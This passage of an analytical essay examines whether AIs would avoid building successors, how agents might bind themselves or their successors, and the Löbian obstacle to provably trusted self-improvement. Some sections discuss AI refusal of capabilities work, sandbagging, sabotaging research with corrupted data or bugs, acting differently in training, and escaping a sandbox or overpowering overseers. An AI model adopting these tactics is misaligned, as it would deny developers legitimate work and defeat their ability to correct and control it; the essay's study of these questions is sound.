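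Coordinating not to build a successor gets harder as the number of AIs grows. KvmanThinking (2025), in *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*, asked how an AI that wanted to keep its values could ever start improving itself. The commenter faul_sname replied that if 99 AIs out of 100 refrain, the successor will come from the one that doesn't care about its goals or wrongly believes they are safe. If each of 100 AIs independently had a 3 per cent chance of being willing to build a successor, the chance that at least one was willing would be about 95 per cent.

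### Who makes the decision

All this assumes that the AI gets to choose. Another commenter in that discussion, Josh Snider, expects AI companies to make their systems do the work as soon as they can. OpenAI's agents already do some research tasks unaided. *Anthropic says world needs option to slow AI development* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that two Anthropic staff members think AI is likely heading towards building better AI, under human direction.

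Developers also have ways to deal with reluctance. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), Salib expects developers to switch off or retrain misaligned systems. In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, Manheim urges AIs to refuse because each model that helps is creating its own replacement, but he concedes that companies can keep trying until they get a model that complies.

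Retraining might fail if a model could tell training tasks from real ones and cooperated only in training. The model could also do poor work on purpose. Salib goes further and imagines AIs sabotaging human research by corrupting data or adding bugs to code. AI progress would probably plateau against developers' wishes only if AIs resisted in ways like these, which is a much stronger assumption than that they would prefer not to have successors.

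Developers could instead build the refusal into the AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers AI systems that carry a guarantee against some forbidden use and help to build a successor only if it will carry the same guarantee. According to the paper, this would probably be extremely hard to achieve over many generations. It would also be risky, because the mechanism is designed to make an AI's goals harder to change, even when developers discover a mistake.

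### Whether an AI cares about the distant result

An AI that fears its successor must care about what happens after its present task. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes reward-seekers, which care only about the reward for their current actions. If building a good successor earns a reward now, they don't care what the successor does later. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* sets a similar condition for AIs that might seize power. For example, an AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from a plan that takes longer. An AI that doesn't care about later outcomes values aligned and misaligned successors equally, so the risk of misalignment doesn't affect its decision.

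Some of today's agents may be like this. In the discussion that KvmanThinking started, faul_sname observed that an agent told to speed up some code is very unlikely to check whether the code will help to train a competitor. Salib excludes narrow tools that aren't aware of their own goals, and warns that using them to improve AI would be seriously dangerous. Current language models are harder to classify because they can explain the argument for declining but might not act on it. GPT-4 could already explain it when Salib wrote the first version in 2023.

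People who put themselves in an AI's position find the reasoning natural. A comment on *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* describes a tabletop exercise in which the misaligned AIs refused to improve themselves rapidly because they didn't think they could control the result. People usually play the AIs in such exercises, so this is weak evidence about real systems.

### Whether a similar successor is easier to align

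A longer comment on the same essay argues that an AI researcher would have an easier task than people do, because it can run a copy of itself and has the process that trained it. That process has already produced one system with the AI's values, so using it again with modest changes might well produce another. The subliminal learning experiments partly support this, since traits passed most readily between models with the same starting point. However, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites evidence that alignment can shift over even a limited series of updates.

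An AI could also keep each step small. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* points out that a human-level AI might begin by building a system only slightly more capable than itself, which is close to the problem people face now. But small risks add up over many steps. Suppose each step doubles the value of the outcome and has a 95 per cent chance of preserving the AI's goals, with failure worth 0. Each step then multiplies expected value by 1.9, but after 14 steps the chance that the original goals have survived is below one half. An AI that maximizes expected value would carry on, while a more cautious one might stop early.

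AIs would not need a general solution to alignment to build a successor, only a next step that was safe enough. I find this the most serious objection to a long plateau in capability, because it applies even to AIs that care about their goals and are free to choose.

### What would count as evidence of a plateau

Progress has not levelled off so far, and METR found an acceleration at Anthropic. This is weaker evidence about what AIs would choose, because people still direct the research. A slowdown would not by itself confirm Salib's prediction either, since a shortage of chips or data could cause one.

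A better test would give a capable model pairs of equally difficult research tasks and lead it to believe that one task in each pair would help train a successor with different goals. The results would support Salib's argument if the model, without being trained to do so, refused that task or did worse on it, and if it became more willing once it could check the successor's goals. The decision problem predicts this change because better checking raises p. Equal performance on both tasks would count against the argument if the model showed in other settings that it cared about long-term results.

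## The case that no agent can bind itself for good

A builder that doubts its successor's goals might still go ahead if it could impose a constraint that neither system could later remove. Philosophers have long debated whether a being with unlimited power could similarly limit itself. In *Evil and Omnipotence*, Mackie (1955) asked whether an omnipotent being can make rules that then bind it. If it can, it stops being omnipotent once it makes them, because there is then something it cannot do. If it can't, there is already something it cannot do, so it isn't omnipotent to begin with.

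Mackie treated this as practically the same question as whether an omnipotent being can make something that it cannot afterwards control. The difficulty lies in the idea of omnipotence, since, as Mackie notes, it makes perfect sense to say that a human mechanic has built a machine that the mechanic cannot control.

### Parliaments and permanent laws

Mackie's solution came from a parallel problem in law. Suppose the British parliament passed a law that forbade every future parliament to nationalise the banks and forbade anyone to repeal it. If the law is valid, parliament is no longer sovereign, but if it is invalid, there is a law that parliament cannot make, so parliament was never fully sovereign.

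Mackie distinguished two powers a parliament can have. First-order sovereignty is unlimited authority to make laws for everyone except parliament. Second-order sovereignty is unlimited authority to make laws about lawmaking, including laws about what parliament may do. A parliament can have both today, but if it has the second, it could take the first away from later parliaments. Likewise, an omnipotent being cannot both be certain of keeping unlimited power to act at every moment and be able to give some of its powers away for good.

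The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar distinction. A lawmaker with continuing omnipotence can pass any law at any time except one that permanently reduces its own power. A lawmaker with self-embracing omnipotence can pass that law too, but loses its omnipotence by doing so.

Suber, in *Attempts to Dissolve the Paradox*, part of a 1990 book on constitutional amendment, argues that these distinctions clarify the problem without removing the contradiction. Suppose a constitution permits any amendment, and lawmakers add an unamendable rule. The new rule forbids something the old one permitted, so by Suber's test the two are inconsistent, even though the old rule authorised the new one and so made it lawful. Simply defining self-embracing omnipotence as a power that can do this without contradiction doesn't solve the problem.

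Suber also doubts that such a rule would last. If a law has authority because people accept it, a later generation can stop accepting a rule that an earlier one called permanent. The rule could last if law were whatever the correct procedures produce, but Suber points out that this theory allows the contradiction without resolving it.

The charge of inconsistency is weaker when applied to machines. It applies to rules that take their authority from an earlier rule and so ought to agree with it. A physical change, such as locking a door that was open yesterday, does not have to agree with what came before. Suber's doubt about permanence applies better to machines, because a rule in a machine's code constrains its successors only while something makes them run that code.

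### What a finite machine can give up

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Omnipotence* explains that the paradox of whether an omnipotent being can make a stone too heavy for itself to lift is a problem only for a being that is necessarily omnipotent at every time. It is possible to make such a stone, and possible to lift a stone one has just made, but nobody can make a stone too heavy for themselves to lift and then immediately lift it. A being that merely happened to be omnipotent could make the stone and stop being omnipotent, or not make it and remain so.

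No machine is omnipotent, so a machine can give up a power without paradox, but it cannot also keep that power. A superintelligence therefore cannot keep the ability to rewrite every part of itself and also contain a part it cannot rewrite.

Giving up a power permanently is harder than giving it up once. If a machine deletes the program it uses to edit its goals but can write another, it has only delayed further edits. It would also have to lose the ability to write such programs, to relearn how to write them, and to get another machine to write them. These abilities have many other uses, so a machine that removed every way to regain the power might have to give up much of its general ability. If it kept improving in other ways, it might find new ways to regain the power.

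People in online debates have used the definition of superintelligence to argue that one could bind itself for good. A superintelligence is better than people at every task, and people can permanently disable themselves, so a system that could not do so would not be a superintelligence. By the same reasoning, it should be better than people at refraining from using its abilities, for the whole lifetime of the universe if necessary. One reply was that powerlessness is a limitation and not a skill, so nothing can be better at it. Another was that a superintelligence could disable itself but would then no longer be a superintelligence.

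The second reply is right and fits Mackie's analysis. Logic does not prevent a machine from destroying itself or one of its abilities. But people who permanently disable themselves are not followed by more capable versions of themselves that look for a way to undo it, so their example doesn't show that a system could bind a successor more capable than itself. The definition doesn't show this either, because if each system in a chain is better at every task than the one before, the successor is better than its builder at escaping constraints as well as at making them.

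### Why people bind themselves

Economists and philosophers have mostly studied a milder problem, in which people expect to want something different later. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths. He plugs his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, so he can hear the song but can't steer towards it or talk the crew into releasing him.

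The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people can need commitment devices even when they are not enchanted. *"Eyes Open" Self Control* credits him as the first theorist to attribute this need to how people discount delayed rewards. The agents in Everitt's model discount exponentially, multiplying a reward's value by γ for each step of delay. With any other pattern of discounting, an agent's preferences can reverse merely because time has passed.

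For example, suppose someone values a reward of size A that is d days away at A/(1 + d), and has to choose between 50 on day 10 and 80 on day 12. On day 0 these are worth about 4.5 (50/11) and 6.2 (80/13), so the person plans to wait for the 80. On day 10 they are worth 50 and about 27 (80/3), so the person takes the 50. Someone who foresees this on day 0 has a reason to put the 50 out of reach. With exponential discounting at γ = 0.9 per day, the 80 would be worth about 30 per cent more than the 50 on both day 0 and day 10.

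An AI with fixed goals and exponential discounting would therefore not need to bind itself against impatience. But it might still want to bind itself in order to influence others. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up options. The usual illustration is a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window leaves the other to choose between swerving and crashing. This works only if the other driver sees it in time and hasn't done the same.

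Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, describes people who try to control their own later behaviour. They act as if two selves took turns in command, and the selves can hardly bargain because they are never present together. A person also can't make a binding promise to themselves, because the person who receives a promise can release the person who made it. A smoker who promises themselves to quit can cancel the promise whenever they want a cigarette. Schelling notes that American law doesn't help, because a weight-loss clinic can't hold clients who ask to leave, even if they earlier asked it to ignore such requests. People therefore rely on physical barriers and on friends.

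A chain of successors would have the same difficulty. If a builder promises only itself to follow a rule, a successor that takes its place can cancel the promise.

In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the philosopher Jon Elster defined self-binding as an act that must set up some causal process in the external world (Rothwell 2025, *Ulysses Rebound*). Someone who knows that their will is weak cannot rely on a decision to decide well later. Elster also suggested that voters use regular elections to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness.

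In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) moved away from the idea that constitutions are mainly a form of self-binding. The historian Jens Arup Seip influenced him by remarking that political actors only try to constrain others, never themselves. Elster thought this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. A builder that constrains its successor is likewise binding something other than itself, which may not share its reasons.

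According to Rothwell, Elster also objected that a person can hand control to an outside institution, but almost nothing outside a society can hold it to its constitution. International bodies such as the World Bank can penalize a society for breaking a commitment but can't prevent it from doing so. A superintelligence more powerful than everything around it would be in a similar position, because nothing else would be strong enough to hold it to its commitments.

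### The toxin puzzle

In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a puzzle that separates intending to do something from being bound to do it. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check for the intention, and if they have it, the money will be in their account by morning and theirs to keep whether or not they drink the toxin. The rules forbid hypnosis, side bets and other tricks that would force them to drink it.

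By tomorrow afternoon the person will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin can't change that, so they will have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. Kavka argued that someone who foresees this tonight can't intend to drink, because people can't form an intention just to get paid for having it. The philosopher David Gauthier later replied that a rational person could adopt the plan and carry it out, since people who reason this way do better. Updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows whichever policy looked best in advance, supports a similar answer.

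A side bet would make the problem easy, because someone who would lose two million dollars by not drinking the toxin could sincerely intend to drink it. Without an arrangement like this, the person has to keep the intention even after reconsidering. An AI that could edit its own goals might instead make itself want to drink the toxin. The scanner would then detect a real intention, but only because the AI had used the kind of trick that Kavka's rules exclude.

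### Binding a more capable later self

Ulysses's ropes held partly because he was no stronger at the mast than when he gave the order. If the later self is more capable, the earlier one has to foresee every way out, because the later self needs to find only one. If there are 1,000 ways out and the earlier self blocks 99 per cent of them, ten remain that it did not think of. How much this matters depends on the commitment device.

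The most direct way for an agent to bind itself is to destroy an ability, as a smoker does by throwing away their cigarettes. This helps the smoker because buying more takes time and effort, but a more capable agent usually needs less of both to regain what it gave up. For example, a system that deleted everything it knew about breaking into computers might work it out again from ordinary technical manuals.

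Destroying information can be more final. Suppose a system encrypts a file with a random key as long as the file, then destroys the key and every unencrypted copy. No successor, however capable, can recover the contents from the encrypted version, because every possible file of that length fits it equally well. But this method works only for facts that nobody could learn again from another source, and few abilities depend on such facts.

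Ulysses also handed power to others, as does a party guest who gives a friend their car keys. Rothwell discusses the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's objection that this relies on the friend's later judgement, which the guest does not fully control, and answers that the loss of control is the point. That is a good answer when the guest is drunk, but a weaker one when the later self is more capable, because it may be able to persuade, deceive or overpower the friend. The wax in the crew's ears also kept Ulysses from persuading them to untie him. Handing over power works only while the other party is stronger than the agent or out of its reach.

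An agent can also arrange a penalty for breaking its own commitment. Suppose it would gain 60 by breaking a rule but lose 100 if caught. It keeps the rule if others are certain to catch it. If greater ability lets it cut that risk to 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 10 and it breaks the rule. It would also break the rule if its new abilities raised the gain to 500. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, finds a related weakness in relying on reputation. If the stakes will rise over time, an agent has a reason to be honest while they are low, whatever it plans to do later. Once they are high enough, it may be able to wipe out everyone who could punish it.

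Schelling observes that legislatures mostly guard against rash decisions by requiring delay. A waiting period helps if the impulse passes before the period ends, but it does little against a lasting increase in ability.

Changing what one wants is different, because a more capable later self need not be a threat. If the change succeeds, the later self won't want to undo it and, by Omohundro's argument, will use its extra ability to protect its new goal. This is consistent with Mackie's result, since the agent can still remove the constraint but never wants to.

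For this reason, changing one's wants is the most promising of these devices, but it binds only in a weak sense. It also has all the problems of passing goals to a successor, such as errors that grow from one successor to the next.

Even a constraint that held could turn out to be a mistake. Schelling imagines someone who has arranged to forfeit money if anyone sees them smoking, and who then learns that they are terminally ill or that a harmless tobacco exists. They would want a way out, but they could also try to use it when they merely craved a cigarette. Elster saw the same dilemma in constitutions, where a rule that nobody can change may prove disastrous, but allowing changes weakens its protection. The dilemma is worse for a builder whose successor will know more than it does, because the successor is more likely to have a good reason to remove the constraint and also more able to make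 a bad reason sound convincing.

### Commitments that other AI systems could check

A commitment influences others only if they believe it. Leskelä reviews several ways AI systems might make credible commitments to one another and finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them.

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that cooperation can be stable even in a single encounter if programs can read each other's source code. In Conitzer's race with r at 3/4, both players start and each ends up with −1/2. Suppose each player instead submits a program that holds off if the other program's text is identical to its own, and starts otherwise. Two such programs both hold off, so each player gets 0. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program starts and the first player can get at most −1/2, so neither player gains by switching.

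*Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this approach has problems when agents cannot fully inspect the code or can change it after the inspection. Today's AI systems are especially hard to inspect because their behaviour depends on weights that nobody can read like an ordinary program. Leskelä suggests that AI systems might eventually redesign themselves to be easier to understand, because agents that others can trust get better deals. Even then, an agent could have secretly prepared something in its surroundings beforehand, such as another program that will act for it.

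Agents that cannot understand each other might jointly build an arbitrator with far more computing power to judge whether their promises are sincere. The arbitrator would have to grow as they did to stay ahead, and it might use more resources than the extra deals were worth. Leskelä also doubts that a large advantage in computing power would be enough. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, yet researchers had mostly failed to understand its nervous system despite years of work.

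Simple automatic devices are easier to verify. Leskelä's example is the Soviet control system that was presumably designed to launch nuclear retaliation with little human involvement. But such a device cannot represent a complicated agreement, and unexpected events can set it off by mistake. A clever agent might also arrange the device's circumstances in advance to avoid ever having to keep its side of the bargain.

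Leskelä expects AI systems to find it easier to commit to cooperation than to threats, because most ways of verifying a commitment require effort from both sides. Two agents that want to trade will both make that effort, but the target of a threat has little reason to help prove that the threat is real. Simple automatic devices are an exception because they work well for destructive threats.

Even a sincere promise is no use if the agent can't carry it out. *Empty Commitments* (2026) proposes ways to measure how often AI agents make promises to users without being able to keep them. For example, an agent might promise to send a reminder tomorrow when it won't be running then.

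*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a method that does not depend on what an agent intends. The agent runs inside a sandbox called the Airlock and can affect the world only through a fixed set of tools. For each use of a tool, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action will keep the terms of a contract whatever happens while the action is under way. A small program checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is correct.

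Their example is a travel agency's AI agent that arranges a trip for a family. It may commit at most 2,000 euros, book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and send the family's passport only to the consulate. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no qualifying rating, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses the booking. The Airlock also refuses when a malicious email prompts the agent to send the passport to someone else. The agency gets its 300-euro fee only after the agent proves that it has booked the trip and that the visa has been granted.

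Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the terms hold throughout the contract for every agent, including a malicious one. This partly solves the problem of a more capable agent, because nobody has to foresee its plans. A cleverer agent can find more proofs, but it can't prove a false statement if the proof system is sound and the checker works correctly.

The guarantee still depends on the sandbox isolating the agent, the tools behaving as described, and the contract expressing what the parties meant. A superintelligence might find a flaw in any of these. The Airlock also hands power to others, so it constrains the agent only while the agent remains inside. In the travel example, the contract expires after 30 days.

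*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) also proposes commitments for a fixed term. Owners of AI hardware could commit their devices to rules that even the owners could not revoke before the term ended, and the devices could prove to others that the commitment existed. Owners could renew early, so that others would have some warning if one of them planned to stop. A fixed term limits the damage from a badly chosen rule, but the constraint lasts only as long as whoever controls the hardware keeps renewing it.

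## Can a builder prove that its successor reasons soundly?

A builder that has given its successor exactly its own goal still needs to know that the successor will reason correctly about how to achieve that goal. The strictest way to find out is to prove it. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent that insists on such a proof cannot obtain one, even for a successor that is almost a copy of itself.

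Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, grew partly out of workshops at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California. The title compares a chain of agents to the identical tiles that cover a floor. The paper's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, describes a tiling agent as one that approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats. The agents in the paper reason by formal proof because logicians had long known how a formal system can refer to itself, while probability theory had no comparable tools.

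### The missing step

In the model, a parent and its offspring share a goal G and a formal system T that includes Peano arithmetic. Both follow one rule, which is to take an action only after proving in T that the action leads to G. An offspring that finds no such proof does nothing, and the model treats that as acceptable. Building the offspring is also an action, so the parent has to justify it by a proof in T. The argument it needs is short:

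1. By its code, the offspring takes an action b only after finding a proof in T that b leads to G.
2. Therefore, if the offspring takes an action b, T proves "b leads to G".
3. Therefore b really does lead to G.
4. Therefore anything the offspring does will achieve G, and the parent may build it.

The parent can establish line 1 by reading the offspring's code, and line 2 follows from it. The difficulty is line 3, which goes from "T proves this" to "this is true". That step is correct only if T is sound, at least for statements of this kind. A person watching would accept it, because people who use Peano arithmetic generally believe its axioms, but the parent has to prove it using only T.

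The parent wouldn't need line 3 if it knew in advance what the offspring would do. If the offspring were going to open a certain valve, for example, the parent could prove for itself that opening the valve leads to G. But MIRI's *New report*, a summary of a 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, explains that a parent able to predict a smarter offspring's actions in detail would already be as smart as the offspring. The parent therefore has to approve the offspring's design on more abstract grounds. MIRI calls this the Vingean principle, after the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge.

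Arbital's *Vingean reflection*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, and from this they concluded that it was trying to win and was good at it. In the formal model, the parent may likewise reason about "every action the offspring might take" but not about any particular one.

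Someone who trusts a player in this way should also treat its surprising moves as probably good. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that an unexpected move by Deep Blue is probably better than the best move the observer had seen, whereas an unexpected move by a program that plays at random is probably a blunder. A builder would therefore lose most of the benefit of a better successor if it vetoed every action it would not have chosen itself.

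Standard decision theory does not fit this principle well. *Vingean Reflection*, a report on the open problems left after a MIRI workshop, contrasts the principle with backward induction, in which an agent starts from the last decision and works back to the first. Such an agent must decide what it would do in every later situation before it can act. With 50 successive choices between two options, there are about 10^15 possible courses of action.

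### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that prevents T from supplying line 3. Let □A be short for "T proves A". Löb's theorem states that if T proves □A → A, then T proves A. In other words, T can prove "if T proves A, then A is true" only for statements A that it can prove anyway.

The proof uses three properties of provability in any system that contains enough arithmetic:

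- If T proves A, then T also proves □A, because checking a proof is a calculation.
- If T proves both A → B and A, then it proves B, and T can prove this fact about itself.
- T proves □A → □□A, which is the first property stated inside T.

It also uses a self-referring sentence L, which Gödel's methods make it possible to write in arithmetic. L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then A". Now suppose that T proves □A → A. T can then carry out the following argument:

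1. L is equivalent to □L → A.
2. If T proves L, it therefore also proves □L → A.
3. If T proves L, it also proves □L.
4. By lines 2 and 3, if T proves L, it proves A. In symbols, □L → □A.
5. By assumption, □A → A, so □L → A.
6. Line 5 is exactly what L states, so T has now proved L.
7. Since T has proved L, it can prove □L, and line 5 then gives A.

The argument works for any sentence A. If A is "0 = 1", then □A → A amounts to the claim that T is consistent. So if T proved its own consistency, it would also prove that 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second theorem.

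In the parent's argument, A is "b leads to G". By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove line 3 for a particular action b only if it can already prove that b leads to G. To prove line 3 for every action the offspring might take, it would have to prove that every such action, even sabotage, achieves the goal. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle also arises for agents that compare expected utilities instead of pursuing a goal that an action either achieves or fails to achieve. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a safe default policy, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that its designers do not fully trust. The component suggests an action and supplies a proof in T that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A simple verifier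 checks the proof, and the agent uses the default if the proof fails. People can see that this design never does worse than its default, provided that T is sound. The agent can't use the same argument to justify a later version of itself, because T can't prove its own soundness. If the designers added that soundness to T as an axiom, T would prove that every possible action is at least as good as the later version's default, which would make that default the worst policy available.

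Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, has the same difficulty. Fallenstein and Soares describe a second difficulty. The machine must prove that a rewrite is better than staying as it is, but it can't rule out that its current axioms are inconsistent. If they are, the unchanged machine could "prove" that any policy is an improvement, and the policy it then adopted might happen to be the best one. The machine therefore can't prove that any particular rewrite is better than staying the same.

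The problem affects even an agent that only wants help with mathematics. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, the mathematician Nik Weaver imagines a machine that builds an assistant to search for proofs in T. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine knows that T proves A, but it cannot conclude A. It has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. The machine cannot fully rely on itself either, because it may have a short proof that a proof of A exists when the proof of A is too long for any machine to write out.

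### Why chains of proof run downwards

A parent whose axioms are stronger than its offspring's can complete the argument. Let T+1 be T plus axioms stating that whatever T proves is true. An agent that reasons in T+1 can prove line 3 for an offspring that reasons in T. Likewise, T+2 adds the soundness of T+1, and T+3 the soundness of T+2.

An agent using T+3 can therefore build one that uses T+2, which can build one that uses T+1, which can build one that uses T. That last agent can't justify a successor with the same axioms. A chain of agents can gain power by adding axioms, but each parent then has to accept an axiom it can't certify. A parent that insists on certifying its successor has to give it weaker axioms. Fallenstein and Soares observe that an agent that starts seven levels above T can rewrite itself only seven times.

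Starting from an infinite level can make the chain of successors longer, but the chain still ends. T+ω combines the axioms of T+1, T+2, T+3 and so on. An agent using it can certify an offspring at any finite level, but not one that also uses T+ω. If it picks level 1,000,000, the chain has at most a million further steps. An agent at T+(ω+1) can build one at T+ω, which must again pick a finite level. Every such chain ends because the levels are labeled with ordinals, the numbers logicians use to count past infinity, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever.

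Each step down also loses some mathematics. The sequences that Reuben Goodstein studied in 1944 are an example. Each starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. That term is written in powers of 3, then replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and so on. The number 3 is 2 + 1, which becomes 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. The next term is 4 − 1 = 3, and since no 4 appears in it, the sequence then falls through 2 and 1 to 0. The number 4 is 2^2, which becomes 3^3 − 1 = 26, then 41, 60 and 83. This sequence keeps growing long after that, and the number of steps before it reaches 0 has more than 121 million digits.

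Goodstein proved that every such sequence eventually reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this. For any particular starting number, Peano arithmetic can prove that the sequence ends. It can even prove the general statement "for every n, Peano arithmetic proves that the sequence from n ends". But it cannot go from "provable for every n" to "true for every n". Peano arithmetic +1 can, so it proves Goodstein's theorem.

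Suppose the goal requires a machine that takes any number from a user, runs the Goodstein sequence starting from that number, and always stops. A parent using Peano arithmetic +1 could prove that the machine meets this requirement and switch it on, but an offspring using Peano arithmetic could not. Having proved Goodstein's theorem, the parent could give it to the offspring as an extra axiom. It could do the same with any finite list of results, but it could not pass on its ability to prove all the others.

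### Why the obvious repairs fail

Designers might try to weaken the rule for acting. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered a rule that approves an action if it is safe or if T proves that it is approved. For any action b, "if T proves that b is approved, then b is approved" follows directly from this definition, so by Löb's theorem T proves that b is approved. The rule therefore approves every action, including unsafe ones.

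Another idea is to let agents trust later versions of themselves that use the same axioms, and hope that the trouble is only a quirk of formal logic. Fallenstein and Soares argue against this with the procrastination paradox. An agent wants someone to press a button but does not care when. At each step, it can press the button or wait. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have good reason to believe that someone will. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Each later self reasons identically, so nobody ever presses the button.

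This argument requires only that an agent trust its successor enough, and its informal version uses no axioms. An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory cannot complete the argument, because it cannot prove that its later self's reasoning is sound, so it presses the button. The Löbian obstacle blocks this bad decision for the same reason that it blocks good ones. A satisfactory solution must therefore let an agent build safe successors without letting it put off its work forever.

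### Chains that need not end

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found two constructions in which a chain of successors can continue indefinitely and no agent reasons in a system weaker than T. One, later known as Marcello's Waterfall, uses systems T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, all of which contain T. An agent that reasons in Tₙ builds one that reasons in Tₙ₊₁.

If the axiom for Tₙ were simply that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true, raising every index by one would turn any proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. T₀ could then certify its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore added a condition: *if the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in set theory*, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. An agent can check any particular n by calculation and so use the axiom. To raise every index in every proof, it would need to know that the check succeeds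 for all n, which would mean proving that set theory is consistent, and T is too weak to prove that.

The drawback is that T₀ proves that set theory is inconsistent, a claim that almost all mathematicians think is false. If the check succeeded for every number, T₀ could certify itself, and T₀ can prove that this leads to a contradiction. It therefore proves that the check fails for some number, which would happen only if set theory were inconsistent. *Vingean Reflection* notes that these agents also fall into the procrastination paradox, because each expects a later one to achieve the goal. A modified version, the Consistency Waterfall, avoids the paradox.

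In the other construction, parametric polymorphism, every agent uses the same system. It contains a symbol κ that stands for some whole number, but the axioms do not fix which one. Under these axioms, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose a parent acting on day 1 has to show that nothing goes wrong up to day 1 + κ. Its offspring acts on day 2 and proves that nothing will go wrong up to day 2 + κ. The parent replaces κ with κ − 1 in that result, which gives day 2 + (κ − 1), or day 1 + κ, as required. Since κ could be arbitrarily large, the agents can repeat this as often as they like.

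Parametric polymorphism avoids the procrastination paradox, but it is unclear what the parameter κ would mean to an agent that used it to reason about the world. The agent trusts its successors only for goals of a suitable form, such as keeping something safe for κ more days.

Fallenstein and Soares describe a chain without such odd beliefs. Fallenstein had proved that an endless sequence of sound systems exists in which each can certify the next for statements that some property holds for every number, provided a computer can check the property for any given number. If the environment is computable, "Up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" is such a property, so an agent can trust its successor's proof that it holds for every t.

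Expected utility fits the same form if the agent discounts the future. With a discount factor of 0.9 and scores between 0 and 1, everything after the first 100 steps is worth less than 0.0003 in total. An agent can therefore replace a claim about an infinite future with a series of claims about finite periods, each with a known limit on how much later steps could change the total. Because every system in the sequence is sound, none of them can prove that someone will press the button if nobody ever does. This construction is the most attractive one for agents that act on proofs, but it doesn't let an agent keep the same axioms, and it doesn't cover goals with no deadline, such as getting a button pressed at some point.

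### Acting on what one may assert

Weaver changes the condition under which a system may act. He adds the predicate "assertible" to arithmetic, which applies to a statement if there is a perfect rational justification for it. If A holds, the system can infer that A is assertible, but it has no converse rule that whatever is assertible is true. It also uses intuitionistic logic for statements about assertibility, so it cannot assume that every such statement is either true or false.

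These restrictions make self-reference harmless. Let S be the sentence "S is not assertible". If S were true, it would be assertible, which contradicts what it states, so the system refutes S. With the converse rule, the system could then infer that S is not assertible because it is not true. That is what S states, so S would also be true. Without the rule, the system can't infer that S is not assertible, and no contradiction follows.

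The system can prove that all of its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This solves the problem of the mathematical assistant, because when the machine learns that the assistant has proved A, it can infer that A is assertible and act without checking the proof.

Such an agent is only as reliable as the arithmetic it starts from. One example is the earlier system of Peano arithmetic with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system stays consistent when assertibility is added, but it then proves that "0 = 1" is assertible. Since everything follows from "0 = 1", Weaver's rule would permit any action.

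Weaver regards an offspring that acts for itself as a much harder case, because the parent has to endorse its judgements in advance. His solution lets the *i*th agent act if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible at κᵢ removes. At two removes, for example, it is assertible that the goal is assertible. The parent's own reasoning adds one remove to whatever the offspring proves, so each κ has to be one larger than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't go down by one forever, so if κ₁ were 7, the chain would soon run out. Weaver instead leaves all the values unspecified. No contradiction can be proved from this, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the values. He concedes that the solution is nonstandard, but thinks the problem as posed is unlikely to have a standard one.

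A designer could avoid the problem by letting the successor think but not act. Weaver suggests that for a machine that rewrites itself, this might mean limiting which parts of its code it may change. Such a machine could still get better at finding proofs, but it could not redesign the part that decides what to do with them.

### Giving up some self-knowledge

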